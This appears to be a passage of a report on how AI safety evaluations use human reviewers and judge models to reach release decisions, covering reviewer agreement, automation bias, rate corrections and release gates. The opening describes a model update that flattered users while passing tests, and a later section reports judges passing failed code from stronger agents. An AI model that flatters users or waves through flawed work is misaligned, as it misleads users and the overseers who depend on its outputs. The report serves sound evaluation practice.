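By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let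 volunteers try a model before launch.

The software developer Willison (2025) concluded that OpenAI had followed its automated tests and A/B tests over the judgment of its human testers. That's fair, but the A/B results also came from people. Experts examining the model's behaviour noticed something that users rating its replies did not.

The case shows that a model can do well on automated tests and please its users despite a serious fault. It doesn't show how often testers' unease is justified, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, blocking every update that worried them would stop many good ones. The case also doesn't show that judges can't detect sycophancy, since OpenAI had no launch test for it. A company can learn more from its own releases by recording testers' concerns before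 each launch and later checking which were right.

### How much do reviewers agree?

Human labels also contain errors, and researchers rarely have better labels to check them against, so they usually measure how much reviewers agree with one another.

Agreement between human reviewers ranges from almost perfect to fairly low. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently graded the suicide risk in 20 posts on a four-step scale and reached kappas of 0.94 to 0.96. The paper presents this as evidence that other clinicians can apply the rubric, not as validation of the labels on the remaining 496 posts, which came from one psychiatrist. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of outputs and reached an alpha of about 0.80. In *DisaBench*, the average kappa was only 0.31.

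Agreement is lower on borderline material. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts chosen from those a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Their kappa was 0.55, and 27.5% of the prompts received a different safe-or-harmful label from the original. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models also disagreed with each other, on 10% to 20% of safety labels, and cites earlier work in which people disagreed more than models did.

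HealthBench provides the most evidence on experts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's response met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If each case has a right answer and physicians make independent errors at a rate *e*, then

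share of cases with disagreement = 2*e*(1 − *e*),

which gives an error rate of about 13% per physician. The true rate would be higher if physicians tend to make the same errors, because agreement can't reveal those.

Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving reviewers the full conversation and clearer questions can therefore help somewhat, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

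Two studies of mental health reached very different results. In Jafari's study, three psychiatrists rated responses on eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about attention disorders, but even on suicide, their ratings were on average only 0.6 points from their mean on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different priorities. One first considered whether a response could hurt someone, another whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture.

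Bentley's clinicians, by contrast, reached an alpha of 0.77. Their form had 30 items, most describing a specific behaviour, such as failing to provide a crisis line, and the worst behaviour determined the rating. The clinicians all worked for one company and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different approaches and gave them one 90-minute training session. Specific questions probably explain much of the better agreement, but they can also hide disagreement, because two clinicians may agree that a chatbot gave a crisis number and still disagree about whether it handled the conversation well.

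By the usual standard, Bentley's judges were as reliable as the clinicians, with alphas of 0.77 to 0.82 against the clinicians' consensus. But their sensitivity was only 77% to 85% for cases that the consensus rated as having high potential for harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha and the lowest sensitivity. A judge can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other and still miss too many of these cases to replace them.

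### Who the reviewers are

Reviewers' backgrounds also affect their labels. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Among the other 104, Latine raters agreed with one another more than any other ethnic group did on one measure, and white raters did on two others.

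In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations, and the majority of the raters disagreed with them on 34%. On 30% of all the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe. Averaging 104 opinions removes most random error, so the experts and raters probably applied different standards. The experts' labels are the natural reference for whether an output breaks the company's policy, but a few in-house experts can't represent all users' views on whether it is harmful.

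Other studies found differences between groups. Women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did in *Just a strange pic* (2025). Annotators in *DisaBench* ranked the categories of harm almost identically, but gave their highest ratings to the harms closest to their own disabilities. Reviewers with similar backgrounds can therefore share a blind spot, just as judges can, and adding more reviewers with the same background won't remove it.

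### Tired reviewers

Reviewers' standards can also drift during a long project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, but the overall kappa of 0.76 still counted as "excellent". In later batches, two of the students also gave long runs of the same label more often, which suggests that they were labelling automatically.

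Some of the decline in agreement may have come from the students no longer talking to each other as they worked, rather than from fatigue. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The software hid their labels from each other, but students working side by side could have talked. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the quality of online workers' labels stayed consistent over time, and notes that they can stop whenever they are tired or bored. Safety reviewers on fixed shifts can't always do that, so their managers should measure agreement batch by batch.

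### Reviewers who defer to a machine

A common way to save effort is to show reviewers the judge's verdict and ask them to confirm or correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online workers, who tagged excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 and other subjects. Five workers tagged each excerpt, and a majority vote determined the final tags. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggested tags chose 81% to 87% of them, compared with 40% for workers who didn't see them. Those who saw the suggestions were no faster but felt more confident.

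This is a serious problem for anyone who uses human labels to test a judge. GPT-4's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, although its own tags had not changed. A safety judge could likewise appear to miss few unsafe outputs because reviewers had accepted its "safe" verdicts.

Experts also defer to automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

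| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that these figures don't carry over directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another study that is closer to the problem of a judge that passes harmful outputs. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking showed they spent less time looking at the lesion.

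Training people to be critical of AI doesn't solve the problem of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Physicians given recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those given correct ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a partial remedy with 72 physicians. Some of them saw a traffic-light signal with each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

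Advice can also make people more accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly raised the chance of a right decision, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved alone. A good judge's verdict may therefore help a reviewer who needs the best possible label for one output, but reviewers measuring the judge's errors must not see it.

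### A sound review procedure

The team finalizes written criteria before anyone reads the outputs. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks for a precise definition of pass and fail, and for separate scores where a judgment has several parts. It also recommends involving clinicians and other specialists, particularly on borderline cases. The criteria should include examples of such cases. Reviewers should see the whole conversation, because missing context causes disagreement unrelated to the output.

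Reviewers need expertise relevant to the hazard and practice on examples before they start reviewing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to report their graders' qualifications and how they recruited them. For disputed social harms, the team should include people from the groups concerned.

Two people then read each output without seeing each other's labels, the judges' verdicts or the model's name. The team should mix outputs that the judges flagged with outputs they passed, because reviewers who know they are reading only flagged outputs effectively know the verdict already.

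A third person settles the disputes. Suppose each reviewer errs on 13% of both harmful and safe outputs, as in the HealthBench estimate, and that they err independently. Two reviewers disagree on 23% of outputs, so 1,000 outputs take about 2,230 readings. The final label is wrong if both reviewers are wrong, or if they disagree and the third person is wrong:

0.13² + 0.226 × 0.13 = 4.6%.

This is a large improvement on 13%, but not enough to treat the labels as exact. With a true failure rate of 5%, a single reviewer would measure 16.7% and the full procedure would give 9.2%, because false alarms on the many safe outputs outnumber the misses. Reviewers will make fewer errors on plain refusals than on HealthBench's medical questions, but a company still has to measure those errors before it compares a human-labelled rate with a strict limit.

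Planted test items are one way to check human reviewers. Schroeder and colleagues mixed two excerpts with well-established tags into each worker's set of 20, and workers failed 11.6% of these checks. Easy items only show whether someone is paying attention, so a safety team should also plant subtle harmful outputs whose labels specialists have agreed on. As with judges, catching all of about 60 such outputs would show that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of similar ones. Repeating some early items later in the project would show whether a reviewer's judgments had drifted.

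Finally, the team should publish the reviewers' agreement figures from before the third person settled disputes. It should report them separately for each hazard and batch, and say how many outputs were harmful. A single overall kappa can hide a decline over time or a hazard on which reviewers hardly agreed.

### Who answers for the decision?

Labelling outputs and taking responsibility for a release are different jobs. A reviewer decides whether a text breaks the rules. Whoever is responsible for the release decides how much risk is acceptable, gives reasons and bears the consequences of a mistake. Even if judge panels become better than people at labelling, it is an open question whether people should remain responsible for releases.

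One argument for leaving the go/no-go decision to humans is that it requires more than accurate labels. Even if a perfect judge model established that 0.3% of a model's answers are harmful, someone would still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable for a product with 500 million users. The answer depends on what the product is good for, who would be harmed and whether they accepted the risk. People who are harmed can also demand reasons and compensation from a company and its managers, whereas a judge model can't be meaningfully dismissed or fined.

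Responsibility may also make people more careful. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that users who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes deference to AI as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the professional to the system. But a reviewer who approves whatever the judges report has made that transfer, and the studies of deference suggest this would happen often.

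A more serious objection is that human discretion can make decisions worse. People wrongly decided to launch the GPT-4o update. A fixed rule that blocked any launch with an unresolved expert concern would have done better. If such rules, applied to accurate labels, generally produced better decisions, a company that insisted on a human choice each time would be accepting avoidable harm.

However, people can be responsible for a decision without making a fresh choice each time. Managers can be responsible for adopting a rule, for the evidence that its judges work and for any exceptions they allow. They can let the rule stop a release automatically, because they can usually reverse a wrong stop, and still require a named person to approve a launch. That person needs the authority to refuse and must see the judges' error rates, the disputed cases and the testers' concerns. Responsibility must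 therefore stay with people, but they don't have to label the outputs or be free to overrule a result they dislike.

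## How do verdicts become a release decision?

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns evaluation results into a decision of go, no-go or further review. For most hazards, it compares a failure rate with a limit. The share of outputs that judges flag is an imperfect measure of that rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out failures the judges missed.

### Correcting the flagged rate

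With its terms rearranged, Collot and colleagues' formula for the rate that a judge reports is

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate,

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for judges.

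Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 outputs (3%) as harmful, and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected rate of harmful outputs is 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. About 130 of the outputs are therefore harmful. The judge correctly flagged roughly 103 of them, and the other 197 flags are false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected rate, with 3% flagged and 80% sensitivity |
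|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5% |
| 98% | 1.3% |
| 97% | 0% |
| 96% | −1.3% |

A negative rate is impossible, so the last row would mean that the specificity estimate was too low for these outputs, perhaps by chance. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 98%, the corrected rate is 1.5% if sensitivity is 70% and 1.1% if it is 90%.

A team that measured the judge's specificity on 500 safe outputs would get 98% if the judge raised ten false alarms and 97% if it raised 15. Those five extra false alarms would lower the model's estimated failure rate from 1.3% to zero.

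### Carrying the judge's uncertainty into the result

The confidence interval for a corrected rate must include the uncertainty about the judge. Many published intervals are far too narrow because they reflect only the number of judged outputs. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, 95% intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while their own intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

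Let *f* be the flagged rate among *n* outputs and *t* the corrected rate. Let *Se* be the sensitivity, measured on *m*ₕ harmful outputs, and *Sp* the specificity, measured on *m*ₛ safe ones. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*ₛ + *t*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*ₕ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

The terms under the square root are the uncertainty from the judged outputs, the specificity and the sensitivity. The interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. Before calculating it, the team adds one or two successes and failures to each sample's counts. Without this adjustment, a judge with no false alarms in a small sample would appear to have a specificity of exactly 100%.

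Suppose the team in the example measured the judge on 500 safe and 100 harmful outputs. The 95% interval then runs from 0 to about 2.8%. More than 90% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so judging another 100,000 outputs would hardly narrow the interval. Measuring specificity on 5,000 safe outputs instead of 500 would narrow it to between 0.6% and 2.0%.

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the human labels between safe and harmful outputs. In this example, the rule gives about ten safe outputs per harmful one, but it assumes that the flagged rate is close to the true rate. The full formula gives about 27 to one. Either split is designed only to estimate the overall rate, so a team that wants to know how often the judge misses a particular harm still needs many harmful outputs.

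The interval doesn't account for errors in the human labels, or for any difference between the judge's error rates on the outputs used to measure it and on those in the test. If the judge does worse on long answers than on short ones, for example, the team can correct each group separately and combine the results, but it needs enough labels in each group.

### When human labels alone are better

With a fixed number of human labels, a team could use them to measure the judge's errors, or it could ignore the judge and count the harmful outputs among them. Lee and colleagues worked out which gives the more precise estimate. If people label a large random sample and the judge labels an unlimited number of outputs, the corrected judge is better when

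*t*(1 − *t*) × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)² > (1 − *t*) × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) + *t* × *Se*(1 − *Se*).

The table shows what this requires of a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal.

| True rate of harmful outputs | Sensitivity and specificity needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 20% | 89.0% |
| 5% | 95.8% |
| 1% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% |

When harm is rare, the judge's error rate has to be lower than the model's rate of harmful outputs. Few judges are that accurate, and the example judge is not. If people labelled 600 random outputs and found eight harmful, the interval for the harm rate would run from 0.6% to 2.6%, narrower than the corrected judge's. The judge's interval also relied on 100 known harmful outputs, and people would have to read about 7,800 random outputs to find that many.

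Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. None met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier test. Both benchmarks measure how often people prefer a model's responses. Harmful responses are usually much rarer than preferred ones, so safety evaluation is likely to be harder for a judge.

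A team can also combine judge and human labels using prediction-powered inference. The team takes the judge's flagged rate over all outputs, then adjusts it by the average difference between human and judge labels on a random sample. If the human flagged rate on that sample is one percentage point lower than the judge's, the team subtracts one point from the overall rate. One version of the method gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative, so with large samples the estimate is never less precise than one based on human labels alone.

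Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much any such combination can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. The judge can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many outputs it reads. In the example ρ² is 0.26, so 600 human labels would do the work of at most about 816.

Their main theorem limits ρ² to at most one half when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed. In a safety test, the model is right when its output is safe. If 99% of a model's outputs are safe, the limit applies to a judge that labels 98% of them correctly. The theorem assumes yes-or-no labels, an estimate with no systematic error, and human labels on a uniformly random sample of outputs.

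A judge can exceed the limit if it makes fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes a quarter as many could, at best, cut the number of human labels needed to an eighth. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task. Recognising harm may well be easier than avoiding it, but if 0.1% of a model's outputs are harmful, the judge would still have to be wrong on fewer than one output in 1,000 to exceed the limit.

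A judge that usually agrees with people won't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. If 1% of outputs are harmful and a program flags 1% at random, it agrees with people on 98% of outputs and reports the right rate of harm, but its flags contain no information about which outputs are harmful. In experiments with exam questions and chat responses, which didn't cover harm, Dorner and colleagues found that judges rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half, and often cut it by much less. The exceptions were judges much stronger than the model they assessed and judges that gave probabilities rather than yes-or-no verdicts.

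Lee and colleagues show that the combined estimate becomes biased if the share of harmful outputs in the human-labelled sample differs from the share in the outputs under test, while the corrected rate does not. But the corrected rate is wrong if the judge's error rates have changed. Before a release, the combined estimate is usually safer, because a team can draw the human-labelled sample at random from the test outputs but can't ensure that the judge's old error rates apply to a new model.

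### What zero failures prove

Human reviewers will sometimes find nothing harmful in a random sample of outputs. If the true rate of harmful outputs is *p*, the chance of finding none among *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 300, that chance is 5% when *p* is 0.99%. Finding none in 300 therefore gives a 95% upper bound of almost 1% on the true rate, in line with the 3/*n* rule for judges' misses.

The judge in the example cleared 9,700 of 10,000 outputs. Suppose people read a random 300 of these and find no harm. The upper bound on the harm rate among cleared outputs is then about 1%, so as many as 97 of them could be harmful. If people also read all 300 flagged outputs and confirm 103 as harmful, the total number of harmful outputs is between 103 and about 200, or between 1% and 2% of all outputs.

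An audit sample is quite likely to contain no harmful outputs even if the judge misses a fair number of them. At 80% sensitivity, the judge would have passed about 26 harmful outputs, and a random sample of 300 from the 9,700 outputs would contain none of them 45% of the time.

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful output. If they catch only 80%, the bound for 300 outputs with no reported harm rises from about 1% to 1.25%. The bound also applies only to outputs like those in the test, so finding no failures on direct requests doesn't bound the failure rate when the model is under attack.

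### Comparing the upper bound with the limit

If a team releases a model whenever its estimated failure rate is below the limit, a model exactly at the limit will pass about half the time. It is safer to require the upper confidence bound on the failure rate to be below the limit. The team must then show that the model is safe enough, and a lack of evidence counts against release.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed such a gate for judge labels. The team assumes the failure rate is at or above the limit until the results show otherwise. It first calculates what share of outputs the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin of 1.645 standard errors, which keeps the chance of a wrong release at about 5%. The standard error includes uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

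The example judge would flag 3.56% of outputs from a model whose failure rate is exactly at the 2% limit. If the team measured the judge's specificity on 500 safe outputs, the margin is 1.06 points, and subtracting it gives a cut-off of 2.5%. The judge flagged 3% of the tested model's outputs, so the model fails, although its estimated failure rate is only 1.3%. With 5,000 safe outputs, the cut-off rises to 3.1% and the same model passes.

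The 5% figure is approximate, because the method relies on a normal approximation that works poorly with very few labels or rare failures. Feng and colleagues suggest exact Clopper-Pearson bounds for those cases. They also warn against using the same labels to choose the best of several judges and to measure its errors, which would make the gate too lenient. In tests on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful answers, their method beat human labels alone only when the judge was good enough, and combining human and judge labels usually worked better.

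When people label a random sample themselves, the exact release gate is a count of the failures in that sample. The table assumes a failure rate limit of 1% and at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose failure rate is at that limit.

| Outputs labelled | Harmful outputs allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
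| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | over 99% |

The chance of a wrong release is about the same in every row, but with a small sample the rule wrongly blocks many acceptable models. A company that can label only 299 outputs will be tempted to relax the rule after a good model fails, so it should calculate these chances before setting the limit.

An overall rate can also hide a serious problem with one hazard. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 outputs for each of 12 hazards. If the failure rate is 6% for one hazard and 0.5% for each of the others, the overall rate is 0.96%, just under a 1% limit. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) tests gates that check each part of an evaluation separately and keep the current model in place if the new one does not pass. Its simulations count a release as wrong if even one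 part is beyond the tolerance.

Requiring a model to pass the check for every hazard increases the number of wrong blocks. A model with a true rate of 0.5% on all 12 hazards would pass each 3,000-output check 92% of the time, but all 12 only 37% of the time, if the results are independent. More labels would reduce wrong blocks, and so would a looser limit for the milder hazards. The requirement doesn't increase the chance of a wrong release, since a model over the limit on any hazard still has at most a 5% chance of passing that check.

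A sensible failure limit also depends on the test prompts. Most safety tests use prompts that are much more dangerous than ordinary requests, so a 2% failure rate on the test doesn't mean 2% of users' conversations go wrong. A limit relative to the current model or a reference system is easier to interpret, although it allows a harmful model to replace an equally harmful one. An absolute limit avoids that problem, but the labels must be accurate enough to show whether a model meets it.

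### Rules for single cases

For the most severe harms, no rate threshold is adequate on its own. If one of 12,000 outputs contains usable instructions for a nerve agent, the failure rate is 0.008%, which would pass almost any limit. But that one output proves that the model can produce such instructions, and a determined user could try thousands of times.

For these harms, a single confirmed case should stop the release. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes such a gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Each check on an output has a setting that determines whether a failure is only recorded, goes to manual review or blocks the whole release, and one blocking failure is enough. Failing any check on a fixed list of safety checks always blocks the release, even if somebody has set that check to "record only" by mistake.

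If a judge finds the cases, people need to confirm them. A judge with 98% specificity wrongly flags about 200 of every 10,000 safe outputs, so a rule that blocked release on any flag would block every model.

A model can also answer the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing business agents, therefore runs each case three to five times and passes it only if every run succeeds. Safety rules require a 100% pass rate, because a prohibited action in one run out of five would still be a breach. When an agent fails in real use, experts turn the failure into a test case, which stays in the test set permanently, even after the agent is fixed.

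Passing all five runs is weak evidence that a model handles a given prompt safely. A model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time would pass all five runs 59% of the time. Rules for single cases can block a release when a harmful answer turns up, but a large sample is needed to put an upper bound on how often harmful answers go undetected.

### Comparing a new version with the current one

When a company updates a model, it can give the same prompts to both versions and compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the current version gives 30 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts and the new one gives 38. If each version had answered a different set of prompts, the difference could easily be due to chance (one-sided *p* of about 0.16).

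But suppose that on the same prompts, 12 answers became harmful and four became safe, while the rest did not change. If the versions were equally safe, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more going the wrong way is

(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 3.8%,

where the numerator counts the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 or 16 heads in 16 tosses. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which *Agentic Behavior Engineering* also uses to compare versions. A two-sided test, which also looks for improvement, gives 7.7%, so the team must choose between them in advance.

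A gate that blocks an update only when this test shows a significant increase in harm is too lenient if the test set is small. If four answers became harmful and none became safe, the one-sided *p* would be 6.25%, and the update would pass. At the 5% level, fewer than five changes can never block an update. A stricter gate requires the upper bound on the increase in harm to be below a margin set in advance. If 12 of 1,000 answers became harmful and four became safe, the estimated increase would be 0.8 percentage points and the upper bound about 1.5 points, so the update would fail if the margin were one point.

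In *SURE*, Han, Jung and Lee tested paired gates on safety evaluations. Their procedure fixes the prompts and the judge's instructions, applies an "exact paired gate" and returns a decision to release, block or escalate. They tried it on 10 pairs of models with 12 judge policies, each using a single judge. The gate rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations.

The choice of statistical test hardly mattered, since alternative paired tests gave the same result in 95 of 96 comparisons. Depending on the update, between 0 and 11 of the 12 judge policies led to a block. That range alone doesn't show how much the judges disagreed, because some updates may really have been worse than others. But no update was blocked under all 12 policies, so a company could have obtained a release for any blocked update by choosing a different policy.

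Han and colleagues also had five people label 300 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. The annotators agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.823 (Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers). Their labels showed that some judge policies were stable but uninformative. For example, a judge that passes nearly everything gives very consistent results but will never block an update.

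Even a good judge can distort a comparison between two versions of a system if it makes different errors on each. Li (2026) measured this in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* using coding agents, whose work automated tests can check. Three judges compared 20 pairs of versions on 250 tasks. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, a change in the judge's errors detectably affected the comparison. In eight, the judge's verdicts alone indicated an improvement that the tests could not establish. The judges also accepted failed code more often when it came from more capable agents. If the same holds for safety, judges may find a stronger model's harmful answers harder to recognise.

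When Li corrected the new version's results with the judge's error rates on the old version, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it magnifies any distortion from a change in the judge's errors. A one-point distortion would become 1.3 points with the example judge and five points with a judge whose divisor is only 0.2.

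Li recommends a paired audit, in which the team gets reference labels for both versions' outputs on the same random sample of tasks. Adding a judge to it helps little. With 80 labelled tasks, the judge narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, partly because two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, leaving few differences to detect.

### Writing the gate down

A gate for one hazard with a limit of 2% could have the following rules.

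- **No-go** if people confirm any output on the list of severe harms, or if the lower bound on the failure rate is above 2%.
- **Go** if there is no such output, the upper bound is below 2%, and the upper bound on the increase over the current version is within the margin.
- **Further review** in every other case, with people labelling a second random sample whose size the team has already fixed.

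The example model has a corrected interval of 0 to 2.8%, so it would go to further review. The person responsible for the release must still approve a go result.

The team should also record how it calculated the rate. Fiedler recommends stating whether the rate is corrected, how many labels the correction used, whether those labels came from the model under test, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. When two versions are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

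The team also has to set the number of attempts in advance. A model with a failure rate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. If the gate allows a second sample, the team can divide the 5% equally between the two attempts. With a limit of 1%, each attempt would then need 368 outputs without a failure, instead of 299.

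## How should a limited review budget be spent?

A release gate needs human labels, but human review costs far more than judges' verdicts. A team that can't afford human review of every output should spend part of its budget on the outputs the judges are most likely to get wrong and the rest on a random sample.

### What judges and people cost

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of setting up a judge in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for the non-profit research organisation RAND. The simplest puts the task and the scoring rubric in a single prompt. In the second, a language model rewrites the rubric; in the third, a model splits it into weighted sub-criteria; in the fourth, the judge checks each required element in a separate call; and in the fifth, software searches for the wording that works best on synthetic examples. The four benchmarks were school essays,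 written answers about biology, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and 596 responses from HarmBench.

Error here is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, as a share of the whole scale. The single prompt generally did best. On HarmBench, its error with GPT-4.1 was 0.098, compared with 0.346 for Prometheus, an open model trained specifically for grading. Having a model rewrite the rubric raised GPT-4.1's error to 0.436.

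An error of 0.098 is weak evidence of how often a judge misses harmful responses. The HarmBench scale ran from 0 to 3, the number of people out of three who had labelled the response harmful. A judge would have about that error if it was completely wrong on one response in ten, or if it was off by one point on three in ten. The figure also combines misses with false alarms.

The savings are much clearer. On two of the benchmarks, Dev and colleagues also paid non-experts to do the grading.

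| Grader | 47 essays | 48 biology answers | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert at $60 an hour | $300 | $240 | $5.00 to $6.38 |
| Non-expert at crowd-work rates | $79.90 | $63.98 | $1.33 to $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1, single prompt | $0.19 | $0.16 | under half a cent |

At their actual pay, the people cost about 1,500 times as much as GPT-4.1, and crowd workers would have cost over 400 times as much. The study reports a crowd-work ratio of 726 for essays, but the costs it lists give about 420. GPT-4.1's error was three percentage points lower than the non-experts' on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be due to chance.

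This was a small pilot with three non-experts per task, none of whom graded the safety benchmark, so it doesn't show that a judge recognises harm as well as people do. The judges were also older models. The savings depend on a team already having expert grades to test its judge against.

Newer judges are still cheap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured costs of about 1.2 cents per judgment for GPT-6 Astra and less than a hundredth of a cent for Jev, the commercial judge that returns only probabilities. Even with GPT-6 Astra, labeling 10,000 outputs would cost about $120, as much as 40 human reviews at $3 each. For an evaluation of that size, using reviewers' time well matters much more than finding a cheaper judge.

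### When an output deserves a human reader

A person should read an output if

chance that the judge is wrong × cost of that error > cost of the review.

If a review costs $3 and an error costs $300, people should read any output on which the judge has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. This assumes the reviewer corrects every error. If the reviewer corrects only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 1.25%.

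Misses and false alarms need separate review thresholds because their costs differ. Suppose a miss costs $600 and a false alarm costs $20. A person should check a "safe" verdict if the chance of harm is above 0.5%, but check a flag only if the chance that it is false is above 15%.

In a release evaluation, how much an error matters depends on whether it could change the decision. One miss among 10,000 outputs lowers the measured failure rate by 0.01 percentage points, which will rarely change the decision for a mild hazard. For the most severe hazards, where a single confirmed case stops the release, one miss can lead to a release that should have been stopped. The same doubt about a verdict can therefore justify a review for a severe hazard but not for a mild one.

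Estimating the chance of error is harder, because judges are often overconfident. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a content-moderation judge was right. The model uses the probability the judge gives each label, the confidence the judge reports, and whether the judge marks the evidence or the policy as inadequate. These marks also help with routing, since a case with missing evidence can go to a senior reviewer and a gap in the policy can go to the people who write it.

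The researchers then tried a range of thresholds on human-labelled examples and kept the one with the lowest cost. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64% as much as an error.

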